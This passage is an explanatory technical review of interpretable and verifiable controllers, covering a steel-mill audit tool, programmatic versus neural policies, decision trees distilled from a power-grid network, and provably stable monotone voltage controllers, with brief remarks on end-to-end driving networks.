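The specifications don't include the force and torque limits either, except indirectly through the rule about speed. So a controller could have three proved safety properties and still overload the mill 13 times. The audit covers only the program, and a proof about overloading would also have to include the physics of the steel, because the force depends on how hot and how thick the slab is when it enters the rollers.

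As in the bin-packing rule c12, some of the controller's readable code had no effect, because it was in a branch that could never run. The condition "if less thickness remains than the largest reduction in the mask" is never true, because the mask never includes a reduction larger than the remaining thickness. It is easy to write by accident because it looks like a reasonable test for the last pass. An engineer could waste time tuning the numbers in that branch.

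### When the audit tool is wrong

The audit tool also had bugs. One caused it to report that it had proved a property for 63 controllers when it had not. Another check compared a formula with itself for all 174 controllers, so it provided no information about them.

A verification tool can easily produce a false proof if it ignores code that it can't translate. Suppose that a controller sets the reduction to zero if less than 0.1 mm remains, and otherwise computes it with an operation that the tool can't translate. A tool that kept only the branch it could translate would treat the reduction as always zero, and go on to prove that it is never too large. Siboni and colleagues describe this problem, which their tool avoids by discarding any value that it can translate in only one of the two branches.

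The solver, Z3, can work correctly in all these cases, because the errors arise in the code that translates a Python program into a formula. An engineer who sees "proved" in a report can't tell whether that translation was correct. One easy safeguard would be to run the tool on controllers with known faults and see whether it rejects them. This test would immediately expose a check that compares a formula with itself.

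### Programs compared with neural networks

The steel study covers one process, in simulation, and doesn't include a neural controller. It therefore can't show how much performance, if any, a mill would give up by requiring readable code. Other recent work compares the performance of readable and neural controllers.

The closest industrial example is job-shop scheduling, where each job needs several machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish everything as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules such as "take the job with the most work remaining". Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, searched for short programs that switch between five such rules. One of their programs begins by calculating

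1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST

from five measures of the state of the factory, such as AM, the share of machines that are free. If the result is positive, the program picks the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise it calculates a second sum to choose between two other rules. With all five measures at 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the "most work" rule applies. If ST, which measures how much the remaining operations differ in length, rises to 0.8, the first sum turns negative and the program switches to the job with the fewest operations left.

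The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, on three sets of standard problems.

| Jobs × machines | Program | Network choosing among the same rules | Best end-to-end network | Conventional solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 9.14% | 16.96% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 × 15 | 5.81% | 13.95% | 2.7% | 0.00% |
| 100 × 20 | 1.02% | 7.06% | 1.7% | 3.90% |

The program easily beats a network restricted to the same five rules. Networks that build or improve whole schedules do better than the program on the first two sets and slightly worse on the largest. But Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, which gives their method an advantage over a network that has to handle problems it hasn't seen.

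They didn't test whether factory staff understand the programs, and leave this to future work. They also describe their programs as easier to verify, but their example of "policy verification" is a plot of 20,000 sampled decisions rather than a proof. The three rules form visible clusters in the plot. Proofs for programs of this size are feasible. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Z3 took 0.49 seconds to verify that a program for driving a simulated race car met a smoothness requirement.

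Results from games are mixed. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote Python controllers for six Atari games and revised them based on how they played. Its first Pong controllers moved the paddle towards the ball, but the paddle kept arriving late. A revision that aimed the paddle at where the ball would be five steps later raised the score from −8 to +18. The programs beat networks trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on three games and lost on the other three, including Pong. The networks trained for 20 million steps, while the programs needed fewer than 60,000 on most games. However, like the Atari tree programs described earlier, they received the objects' positions instead of the screen image.

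Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolved a 59-line program to land a simulated spacecraft. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a PPO network, but its average score was much lower, at 144 compared with 214. The program tended either to land well or to fail completely, while the network was more consistent. The search scored each program on ten flights, and if the published success rates also come from only ten flights, the program landed successfully just one more time than the network.

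This kind of search can go wrong when its objective is incomplete, just as the steel audit went wrong because its specification was incomplete. Ahmed and colleagues also produced controllers for simulated walking robots, some of which earn points just for staying upright. Their humanoid scored 473 points but finished the median run 44 centimetres behind where it started.

Researchers have often claimed that programs work better than neural networks in unfamiliar conditions. The 2019 racing study found that its neural drivers crashed significantly more often than its programs on new tracks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined four papers with findings like this and suspected that the racing programs had done better because they drove more slowly. They retrained the networks with a smaller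 reward for speed. On one training track, the networks' average lap slowed from 54 seconds to 77, compared with 61 for the program. Of the 13 networks that learned to finish that track, 76% could then complete one new track and 69% another, where all the faster networks had crashed. On a second training track, only four of the 15 networks learned to finish, but all four then completed both of the new tracks they were tested on.

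## Power-grid switching: a decision tree copied from a neural network

Google's scheduling rule and the steel controllers came from searches that produced code directly. Engineers can also train a neural network first and then copy its behaviour into a structured policy. Researchers have tried this on power grids, where a bad decision can cause a blackout and operators want to check a recommendation before acting on it.

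### Rerouting power at substations

Electricity spreads over every path between generators and consumers, so operators can't simply send it down the line they prefer. A line that carries too much power heats up, and if the overload lasts, protection equipment disconnects it. The power then shifts to other lines and may overload those too.

Operators can reduce the power flowing through a line by changing the connections at substations. In the usual model, each substation has two busbars, conductors to which lines, generators and loads attach. With everything on one busbar, the substation acts as a single junction. Moving some lines to the other busbar splits it into two junctions, which redistributes the power over new paths. This is cheaper than paying power stations to change their output, and nobody loses their supply. But there are 32 ways to divide six connections between two busbars,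 and a switch at one substation changes the flows at others.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a neural network with PPO to control a small simulated power grid, then copied it into a decision tree using a simpler method related to VIPER. The grid has 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Every five minutes, the policy chooses among 219 switching actions. The main measure of stress is ρ, a line's load as a fraction of its limit.

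### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER to produce policies that software could verify. The trained network serves as a *teacher*, and the method repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later one.
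2. Label each state with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these examples to a pool that holds all the earlier ones.
4. Draw a training set from the pool, choosing states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
5. Fit a new decision tree to the training set. A standard algorithm finds the question that best separates the teacher's actions, then does the same within each branch.

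At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

The weight in step 4 depends on two quantities. V(s) is the total reward the teacher can expect from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the policy takes action a first and the teacher takes over afterwards. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all actions. It measures how much the worst possible action would cost.

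Suppose a grid has only two states and two actions, and the reward is the number of hours until a blackout. The pool contains 100 examples:

| State | Examples | Q(leave alone) | Q(switch) | V | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, busiest line at 60% | 90 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| Stressed, busiest line at 98% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

Suppose the tree is so small that it must take the same action in both states. If every example counts equally, the best choice is "leave alone", which matches the teacher in 90 of 100 examples. With the weights, the calm examples count for 90 × 2 = 180 and the stressed ones for 10 × 80 = 800, so about 82% of the training set comes from the stressed state and the tree learns to switch. It then matches the teacher in only 10 of 100 examples, but the total weight of its mistakes is 180 instead of 800.

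With two actions, the weight is exactly how much worse the wrong action is than the right one. With 219 actions, at least one is probably disastrous in almost any state, so the weights may separate calm states from stressed ones less sharply. Teachers trained with PPO supply action probabilities instead of Q values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities in their place. These reflect how unlikely the teacher is to choose an action, which may not match how much harm the action would do.

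Bastani and colleagues prove an identity that explains why the tree has to act during training:

teacher's score − tree's score = expected sum of [V(s) − Q(s, tree's action)],

where the sum runs over the states that the tree itself reaches. A tree trained only on the teacher's runs has no examples of what to do after its own first mistake. In their 2025 evaluation, Kohler and colleagues found that copying from the teacher's runs alone did worse than letting the student act, both on simple control tasks and on simulated robots.

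The evidence for the weighting is less consistent. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for perfect play, while the same loop without weights needed 7,967. But in 2024, Kohler and colleagues tried both versions on Pong with trees whose questions could compare two variables, and found no such advantage. Theory doesn't settle whether weighting helps either, because the performance bound that Bastani and colleagues prove for the weighted method doesn't extend to decision trees.

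### Early proofs about copied trees

Once a tree has replaced the network, researchers can try to prove how it will behave, as the 2018 study showed with a toy version of Pong that has a single paddle. A 31-node tree scored perfectly in 50 test games, and Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it could never lose. They needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again from the new position. Z3, the solver from the steel study, found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle moves back and forth and misses it.

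Because the policy was a tree, the region where it chose badly could be found and handled by adding one question at the top. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem.

To balance a pole on a moving cart, a tree with a single question was enough for a perfect score. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten steps and under a simplified version of the physics. In a variant where the cart didn't have to travel, both the network and its tree again got perfect scores, which only required that the pole not fall, but neither would reliably bring it to rest upright.

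They couldn't prove that a tree wins the original Pong, because they had no model of the game's dynamics. They could compute how far the inputs would have to change before the 769-node tree changed its action, which took under three seconds for each state. For a neural network, Reluplex needed between 12 and 649 seconds in each of four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

### The grid experiment

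Dmitruka and Freivalds simplified the copying in two ways. They collected states only from the teacher's runs. Instead of weighting these states, they kept only those in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each state they recorded three actions sampled from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels.

They limited the tree to 100 leaves. It has 199 nodes, and reaching a decision takes at most 18 questions. They also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees. It has 190,628 nodes, far too many to read. They tested everything on 100 simulated periods of up to three weeks that were not used in training.

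| Policy | Agreement with teacher | Average survival | Periods completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching | – | 5.5 days | 3 of 100 |
| Neural teacher | – | 13.5 days | 37 of 100 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 16.4 days | 59 of 100 |
| Random forest | 63.3% | 16.4 days | 59 of 100 |

The tree outperformed the network it was copied from. Dmitruka and Freivalds think this is partly because the teacher sometimes chose at random between actions it rated similarly, while the tree always chooses the same action in the same state. If so, a teacher that always took its top-rated action might have closed some of the gap. Trees are also good at handling yes/no facts such as which busbar a line is on. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise finds trees best suited to tasks with categorical inputs.

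The teacher network was not a very strong baseline, because its training had only partly converged and PPO on its own is not the best available method. In *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), a learned policy with a separate decision mechanism beat plain PPO on three test grids, and a specialised switching method did even better on the largest. The tree also failed to keep the grid running for three weeks in 41 of the 100 periods.

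A small tree may have been enough because the teacher mostly chose between two actions in stressed states, one at substation 8 and one at substation 3. The largest leaf visible in the top three levels of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always outputs the substation 8 action. The study didn't test a policy made of only the top few questions, so it is unclear how much the rest of the tree contributes.

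In one of the completed periods, the tree briefly pushed a line above ρ = 1.2, 20% over its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the run continued and still earned a high reward. Dmitruka and Freivalds take this as a sign of a reduced safety margin and describe the tree as "an interpretable controller candidate, not a safety-certified system". They didn't attempt formal verification, and they recommend adding action filters and a conservative fallback before anyone deploys the tree.

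### Agreement on single decisions

The forest agreed with the teacher much less often than the tree did, but the forest and the tree survived for almost exactly the same number of steps over the 100 periods. So agreement was a poor guide to performance on this grid.

A copy's rate of agreement with its teacher can also be misleadingly high. Bastani and colleagues describe a long corridor with a large reward just off the left-hand side and a slightly smaller one at the right-hand end. The teacher walks left and turns off at the last moment to collect the larger reward. A copy that always walks left matches the teacher everywhere except at the turn but gets no reward, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly as much reward as the teacher.

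Small disagreements between a tree and its network also add up over a run. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) copies networks that coordinate small teams of simulated drones into decision trees, which chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, a drone making 200 decisions would match its network on every one in only about 1.4% of runs. Most of the differences may be harmless, but each one can lead to a state the network would not have reached.

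A sequence of actions can sometimes cause problems even when each action is fine by itself. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that balances a pole by applying smoothly varying forces. The tree closely matched those forces on recorded states and kept the pole up in all 50 tests. But a tree can output only as many different forces as it has leaves, and when this one ran on its own, it kept rapidly reversing the direction of the force. The reward didn't penalise these reversals, which would wear out a real motor.

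### The cost of a smaller tree

An accurate copy often needs a large tree. In Pong, a VIPER tree with 31 nodes broke even against the built-in opponent and one with 127 won by 20 points, but winning by the maximum of 21 took 769. Each of the drone trees has about 1,800 questions. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, remark that trees as large as VIPER's are meant for systematic verification rather than interpretation.

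Researchers who want people to read the trees set much lower limits. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) allowed at most six questions on any path, and so at most 64 leaves. By that standard the grid tree is too big, but it uses questions that grid operators already ask, such as "Is this line on busbar 1?", and leaf counts don't measure that advantage.

To get a smaller tree, Ringer and Tokic started with up to 1,024 leaves and tried three pruning methods. The most successful one counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes, and runs the policy again. If the reward has fallen too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing fewer.

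On a simulated spacecraft-landing task, the full tree earned 90% of the teacher's reward. With 654 leaves it earned 83%, and with 126 it earned 62%. The figure then rose to 78% with 32 leaves and fell to 70% with 29. Rewards varied a lot between landings, so some of these changes are probably noise. Still, the 32-leaf tree is a much better choice than the 126-leaf one, and finding it required testing smaller trees after the first large drop in reward.

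Pruning by visits seems risky for a power grid because a policy seldom uses the branches that handle rare emergencies. The reward check protects those branches only if such emergencies occur in the test runs. Ringer and Tokic point out that nobody has tested whether fewer leaves make these trees easier for people to understand.

### Training the tree directly

Copying has a more basic drawback when the tree must be small. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a game in which an agent must cross a slippery 12 × 12 grid without falling into holes. The teacher often travels through the right-hand side. A tree with eight leaves can't reproduce that route and never reaches that side, but VIPER still used some of the leaves to copy the teacher's moves there. This left too few for the part of the grid the tree reached. On a scale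 where 0 is random play and 1 is the best possible policy of any size, VIPER's tree scored 0.19.

Vos and Verwer instead wrote the task as one optimisation problem, with the tree's questions and actions as the unknowns. A solver searches for the eight-leaf tree with the highest expected reward, and given enough time it can prove that no better one exists. Their tree scored 0.68 on the same grid. Across 13 tasks, their trees did at least as well as VIPER's on 11 and came close to the best possible policy on eight.

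The method needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition between them, and it slows down as the list grows. On tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, VIPER was still ahead after two hours. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) split the problem into smaller steps and applied it to tasks with up to 7,958 states, with mixed results. Even a 14-substation grid is far beyond this, because the load on each line can take any value.

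Vos and Verwer's later method, described in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), doesn't need a full model of the environment. It trains a tree by trial and error, much as PPO trains a network. With at most 16 leaves, it performed about as well as VIPER overall, though each did better on some tasks. VIPER did badly wherever its teacher did. In a game where a tiger chases an antelope, the teacher scored 0.19 and VIPER's tree 0.27, while the directly trained tree scored a perfect 1. Marton and colleagues also train trees directly, and theirs average about 50 nodes.

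The loss of performance depends heavily on the task. The table compares trees with neural networks in several of these studies, using the better of the two methods where a study tried both.

| Task | Source | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Vos and Verwer | up to 16 | 494 | 493 |
| Swinging a pole up, then balancing it | Vos and Verwer | up to 16 | 444 | 599 |
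| Two-legged walking robot | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Running robot ("half-cheetah") | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Running robot ("half-cheetah") | Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The last two rows used different teachers, so the extra leaves may not be the only reason for the smaller loss. For the swinging pole, Vos and Verwer found that trees needed between 64 and 128 leaves to approach the best results, and they describe even a tree with 29 nodes as possibly too large to interpret exactly. The grid study didn't include a directly trained tree, so it can't show whether 10 or 20 leaves would have been enough for one.

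### The tree doesn't explain the network

An engineer who used the copied tree to find out why the network had made a switch would probably get the wrong reason. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the network's and the tree's choices changed. The network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, especially line 11, whereas the tree depended mostly on which busbar each element was connected to. These measurements need some caution, because busbar positions and line loads affect each other.

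This difference could also matter in operation. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that rules based on the grid's connections may work badly when the layout stays the same but electrical conditions change.

Proofs about the tree don't apply to the network either. The fault that Z3 found in the toy Pong tree was absent from the original network, and Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether the network had other faults. Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties on a model built from their drone trees, and 16 held, including a 1% limit on the probability of a collision. They had to run simulations to find out whether the networks behaved the same way. For seven drones, the model gave a collision probability of 0.41% and the simulations gave 0.38%.

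This close match is test evidence, not a guarantee. Even the model's figure relies on estimates of how neighbouring drones behave. Farooq and Iqbal calculate that errors in these estimates could add as much as 1.68 percentage points in the worst case. They write that the total would still be well below 1%, but it would be about 2.1%.

None of this is a problem if operators deploy the tree itself, because its questions then determine every action. If they keep the network in charge and use the tree to explain it, the tree is a post-hoc explanation and has the weakness Rudin described in credit scoring. On the simulated grid, it would misstate the network's action in about one in five stressed states.

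## Voltage control: stability guaranteed by the shape of the policy

The decision tree for switching substations was readable, but nobody had proved anything about it. Voltage control researchers have mostly used neural networks that nobody needs to read, and restricted how each one can respond so that a group of them is provably stable. Reluplex and similar tools check a network after training. Here the proof comes before training and covers every network that meets the restriction, so retraining doesn't require a new proof.

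### Why local voltage swings

Drawing power from a line lowers the voltage along it, and feeding power in raises it. The voltage can drop within seconds when a cloud passes over a street full of solar panels, and it can also drop when batteries or electric cars start charging. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) gives the standard requirement as staying within 5% of the rated value, or between 104.5 and 115.5 volts for a 110-volt supply.

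Utilities have traditionally corrected voltage with mechanical devices such as adjustable transformers, which are too slow for these swings. Inverters, the electronics that connect panels and batteries to the grid, are much faster. An inverter can shift the local voltage by changing its *reactive power*, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Most local grids have no real-time communication, so each inverter has to act on its own voltage measurements.

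### How a correction can make things worse

Let e be the voltage error at one location, meaning the measured voltage minus the target. At each step the controller absorbs k·e more reactive power than before, where k is the strength of its response. Each unit absorbed lowers the voltage by x, the grid's sensitivity at that point. The new error is

e − xke = (1 − xk)e

and after n corrections it is (1 − xk)ⁿe. This shrinks to zero only if 1 − xk lies between −1 and 1, which means that k must lie between 0 and 2/x.

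Suppose x is 0.5 volts per kilovar (kvar, the usual unit of reactive power), so that the limit on k is 4. The voltage starts at 118, 8 volts too high:

| Response k | 1 − xk | Start | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kvar per volt | −0.5 | 118 V | 106 V | 112 V | 109 V |
| 5 kvar per volt | −1.5 | 118 V | 98 V | 128 V | 83 V |

With k = 5, every correction pushes in the right direction but is too large, a fault that appears only in the closed loop.

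This controller is unstable even though it is a formula with one number in it, about as readable as a policy can be. Controllers used in practice can have the same problem. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* that droop control, a simple rule adopted in the industry standard IEEE 1547, can become unstable if engineers choose its settings badly.

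### Several controllers on one grid

Controllers that are stable alone can be unstable together. In a small example from Cui, Li and Zhang, two locations have sensitivities of 0.20 and 0.97 to their own inverters, and each inverter also shifts the other location's voltage by 0.16 per unit. If each location is considered separately, the limits on k are 10 and about 2.06, so responses of 9.9 and 2.0 are within these limits. But when the two controllers run together, those responses can make the errors grow by 67% at every step. Responses of 7.3 and 1.5 would be safe.

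Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, proved a theorem for a whole network of such controllers. Each one sets how fast its inverter changes its reactive power, using only the local voltage. The theorem requires three things of every controller, along with a smooth response:

- It makes no correction while the voltage is in the allowed range.
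- Outside the range it pushes back, and always pushes harder the further out the voltage is.
- Its response has no upper limit as the error grows.

Then, from any starting voltages and for any fixed pattern of demand and sunshine, the voltages converge to the allowed range.

The theorem has no limit like 2/x because it treats time as continuous. A controller that corrects constantly doesn't wait between readings, so it can't overshoot. Feng and colleagues extended the result to controllers that act every ΔT seconds, which do have a limit. For one location, the response per second must stay below 2/(xΔT). If the unstable controller above made its corrections ten times a second, each a tenth as large, the error would shrink by a quarter every time. Real inverters typically take thousands of readings a second, so the limit seldom matters in practice. On one 13-location test grid, slightly less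 than one correction a second was enough.

### The Lyapunov function behind the proof

It is impossible to check every path the voltages could take, so the proof uses a *Lyapunov function*. This is a number computed from the state of the system. It is zero when the system is where it should be, positive everywhere else, and always falling until the system gets there. An example is the height of a ball above the lowest point of a bowl of thick syrup as it rolls down the side. If the height always falls until the ball reaches the lowest point, the ball must end up there, whatever route it takes.

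For one location, we can use e². Each correction multiplies it by (1 − xk)², which is below 1 exactly when k is between 0 and 2/x. With k = 3, e² falls from 64 to 16 to 4, while with k = 5 it grows from 64 to 144 to 324.

For the network, Shi and colleagues use

V = ½ Σ uᵢXᵢⱼuⱼ

where uᵢ is the correction at location i, Xᵢⱼ is the effect of the inverter at j on the voltage at i, and the sum runs over all pairs. On a grid that branches like a tree, V is positive whenever any inverter is correcting. Its rate of change works out as

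dV/dt = Σ (slope of uᵢ) × (rate of change of voltage i)²

The squares are never negative, and the slopes are never positive because uᵢ measures reactive power added and so falls as the voltage rises. V therefore can't increase. It could stop falling before reaching zero only if every voltage outside the range stopped changing. But V is also half the sum of each correction times its voltage's rate of change, so in that case V would already be zero and no inverter would be correcting.

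The sensitivities affect the size of V but can't change the sign of dV/dt, so the theorem applies even when they are unknown, as long as corrections are frequent enough.

### Building a network with the right shape

An ordinary neural network could learn a response that rises, dips and rises again, and the theorem wouldn't cover it. Cui, Li and Zhang use a design that rules this out, as do Shi and colleagues. It is easiest to describe with the sign reversed, so that the correction rises with the error. The network has one layer of neurons, which switch on one after another as the error grows. The slope of the output at any point is the sum of the weights of the neurons that are on. If every running total of the weights is positive and below k, the output always rises and its slope never exceeds k.

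Suppose three neurons switch on at errors of 0, 2 and 5 volts, with weights 1, 2 and −1.5. The slope of the response is the running total of these weights, so it is 1 at first, 3 from 2 volts and 1.5 beyond 5 volts. The negative weight does no harm because the total stays positive. If the limit on the slope is 4, this network is safe. A mirror-image set of neurons handles voltages that are too low.

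The training algorithm can adjust the slopes directly and calculate the weights from the differences between them. If it keeps each slope between 0 and the limit, every network it tries has the required shape, so the controller never destabilises the modelled grid during training.

The restriction still allows a wide range of responses. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020) prove in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* that networks of this design can come as close as desired to any reasonably smooth, bounded response that rises through zero.

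These controllers are partly interpretable. Each has one input and one output, so an engineer can plot its response as a curve and read off what it will do at 117 volts. But the curve doesn't explain why the response steepens at 2 volts, and no one can predict from the curves for fourteen inverters how the voltages will move when all of them act at once.

### Results against unconstrained networks

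Shi and colleagues used DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train both unconstrained networks and monotone networks, whose output moves in only one direction as the input rises. They compared both with a linear rule. Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on four more simulated grids and also tuned the linear rule. Each test used 500 disturbances. The middle three columns give the average number of steps until the voltage recovered.

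| Simulated grid | Linear rule | Monotone network | Unconstrained network | Unconstrained failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 locations (Shi and colleagues) | 48.4 | 32.0 | 42.9 | 30–40% |
| 13 locations, single-phase | 5.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 | about 4% |
| 123 locations, single-phase | 41.3 | 32.4 | 73.9 | about 63% |
| 13 locations, three-phase | 19.8 | 14.6 | 73.3 | 66% |
| 123 locations, three-phase | 18.2 | 12.7 | 59.8 | 57% |

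The monotone networks restored the voltage in every test. The unconstrained networks were much less reliable, even though their training penalised voltage errors.

When an unconstrained network succeeded, it was often faster. On the three-phase grid with 13 locations, it took 5.4 steps on average, compared with 14.6 for the monotone network. Its average covers only the third of disturbances it could handle, which may have been the easier ones, but Feng and colleagues accept that the restriction reduces performance somewhat. The linear rule is even more restricted, since only its slope can be adjusted, and it was slower than the monotone network on every grid.

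The monotone network also performed about as well as model predictive control, the planning method mentioned earlier for heating. On the single-phase grid with 13 locations, the planner took 4.55 steps and the network 4.47, even though the planner had the exact sensitivities of a simplified grid model. This is probably because the network had trained on a more realistic simulator. The planner also needed 450 milliseconds for each decision, and the network 0.37.

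Cui, Li and Zhang tested how much the choice of slope limits matters. On a 33-location grid, the average penalty for voltage error and control effort was 0.44 for the linear rule, 0.38 for monotone networks that all had the same limit, and 0.36 for monotone networks that each had their own. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing a curved response.

### The same shape for frequency

Grid frequency drifts when generation and demand don't match, and inverters can correct it by changing the active power they supply. Cui, Jiang and Zhang proved that the grid returns to a stable frequency if every inverter's response rises with the frequency error. The result holds for almost any layout and equipment, provided the alternating currents at connected points start less than a quarter of a cycle apart, as they do in most normal operation.

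They also trained an unconstrained network on a simulated New England grid with ten generators. When they ran it, the frequency swung wildly, even though its training score had levelled off, which engineers often take as a sign that a controller has learned its task. Each training simulation covered only two seconds, so a good score was weak evidence of stability.

### What the guarantee assumes

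All of these voltage proofs use a simplified model in which voltage changes in proportion to power. Real grids also lose power in the lines, which makes the relationship nonlinear. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* that stability from any starting point in the simplified model implies stability on the real grid only from starting points close enough to equilibrium. They leave the question of how close to future work. The answer matters a lot because people most need the guarantee during large disturbances. *NEO-Grid* (2025) models the nonlinear relationship with a neural network, but its convergence guarantee still applies only to the simplified version.

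The proofs also assume that demand and sunshine stay fixed while the voltages settle. That is reasonable if the inverters respond much faster than cloud cover changes. But the basic theorem doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so it doesn't guarantee that voltages will recover before they damage appliances.

Slope limits require a good estimate of x. Cui, Li and Zhang assume that utilities can work out the sensitivities from smart-meter data, but *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) cites frequent changes in grid layout and sparse measurements as reasons why precise models are hard to obtain. If a utility reroutes a line and x rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the same controller with k = 3 that was stable before now multiplies the error by −1.4 at each step, so the error grows. A controller with k = 1 would have been a better choice, because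 it also halves the error at each step when x = 0.5 and stays stable until x reaches 2.

Equipment limits prevent inverters from increasing their response indefinitely, which breaks another assumption. At each step, the controllers in Yuan and colleagues' study move the inverter's setting part of the way from its current value to a new target. Both values are within the inverter's range, so the new setting is too. If the steps are small enough, the voltages converge to a single resting point.

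However, a mathematically stable system may still settle at a voltage outside the allowed range. If the voltage is 118 and the inverter can absorb only 3 kvar, it lowers the voltage by 1.5 volts to 116.5, which is still a volt too high. A customer without a controlled inverter may have the same problem even where equipment limits aren't an issue, because Feng and colleagues can guarantee the voltage only at locations that have a controller.

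### Wider guarantees and looser ones

Yuan and colleagues also relax the rule that each controller must be monotone by itself. If some inverters can share measurements, the controllers only need to satisfy the condition collectively. They can then get closer to the best settings for the whole grid, and the guarantee holds even if communication links reach only some of the inverters. However, a controller with six voltages as inputs can no longer be plotted as a curve.

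Voltage control has a known Lyapunov function. For systems without one, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a second neural network to serve as one. The network's design ensures that the function's value is positive away from the target, and a solver then checks that this value falls as the system evolves. The method also computes a region from which the system is certain to return to the target, which the voltage proofs don't provide for real grids. So far they have applied it to a pendulum and a path-following task, both much smaller than a grid. *Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) instead limits how much the connected controllers can amplify a disturbance.

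Some recent papers use the word "guarantee" more loosely. *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems* (2026) aims for "100% interaction stability" by moving any unsafe action into a safe region, much as a shield would. But a neural network trained on measurement data determines that region, so the system can let an unstable action through if the network is wrong about an operating point.

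It is unclear whether any monotone neural controller has run on a live grid. The experiments by Shi, Feng, Yuan and both groups led by Cui were all simulations. Yuan and colleagues describe the University of California, San Diego microgrid as a "real-world testbed", but they simulated it using operational data from the campus. Shi and colleagues also used real solar and demand data in one simulation, with corrections every six seconds. The voltages recovered, although their continuous-time theorem doesn't strictly cover corrections spaced that far apart.

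## Driving: rule-based safety checks around neural networks

Researchers could prove voltage controllers stable because each one had a single input and a response that could be plotted on a graph. Nobody can prove the same for a network that drives a car from video. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, estimated in the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the network takes in about two billion tokens (small chunks of data) for thirty seconds of driving and outputs about two, for steering and acceleration.

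Companies have put such networks on public roads anyway, while aviation authorities are keeping them out of the most critical functions for now. Some developers add a separate safety check around the network, and others rely on a human driver and crash statistics.

### Three designs on the road

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, uses a single *end-to-end* network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. Tesla previously used separate modules for detecting objects and planning. Elluswamy said that these were easier to debug, but that they could fail to pass on important information and that engineers struggled to write down what people want from a driver. For example, a car on a two-way road can avoid a puddle by briefly using the oncoming lane. A programmer would have to assign one penalty to driving through the puddle and another to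 crossing the line, whereas a network can learn from examples.

To make the network easier to audit, Tesla can prompt it for other outputs, such as a 3D map of occupied space, the positions of traffic lights, or an explanation in words. Elluswamy said this "sort of gives some guarantees" about safety, but it doesn't prove the car is safe. He also said only the driving commands matter in the car and everything else is auxiliary. A network could mark a pedestrian correctly on its map and still produce a steering command that doesn't account for them. These outputs help engineers find faults, but they have much the same weakness as post-hoc explanations.

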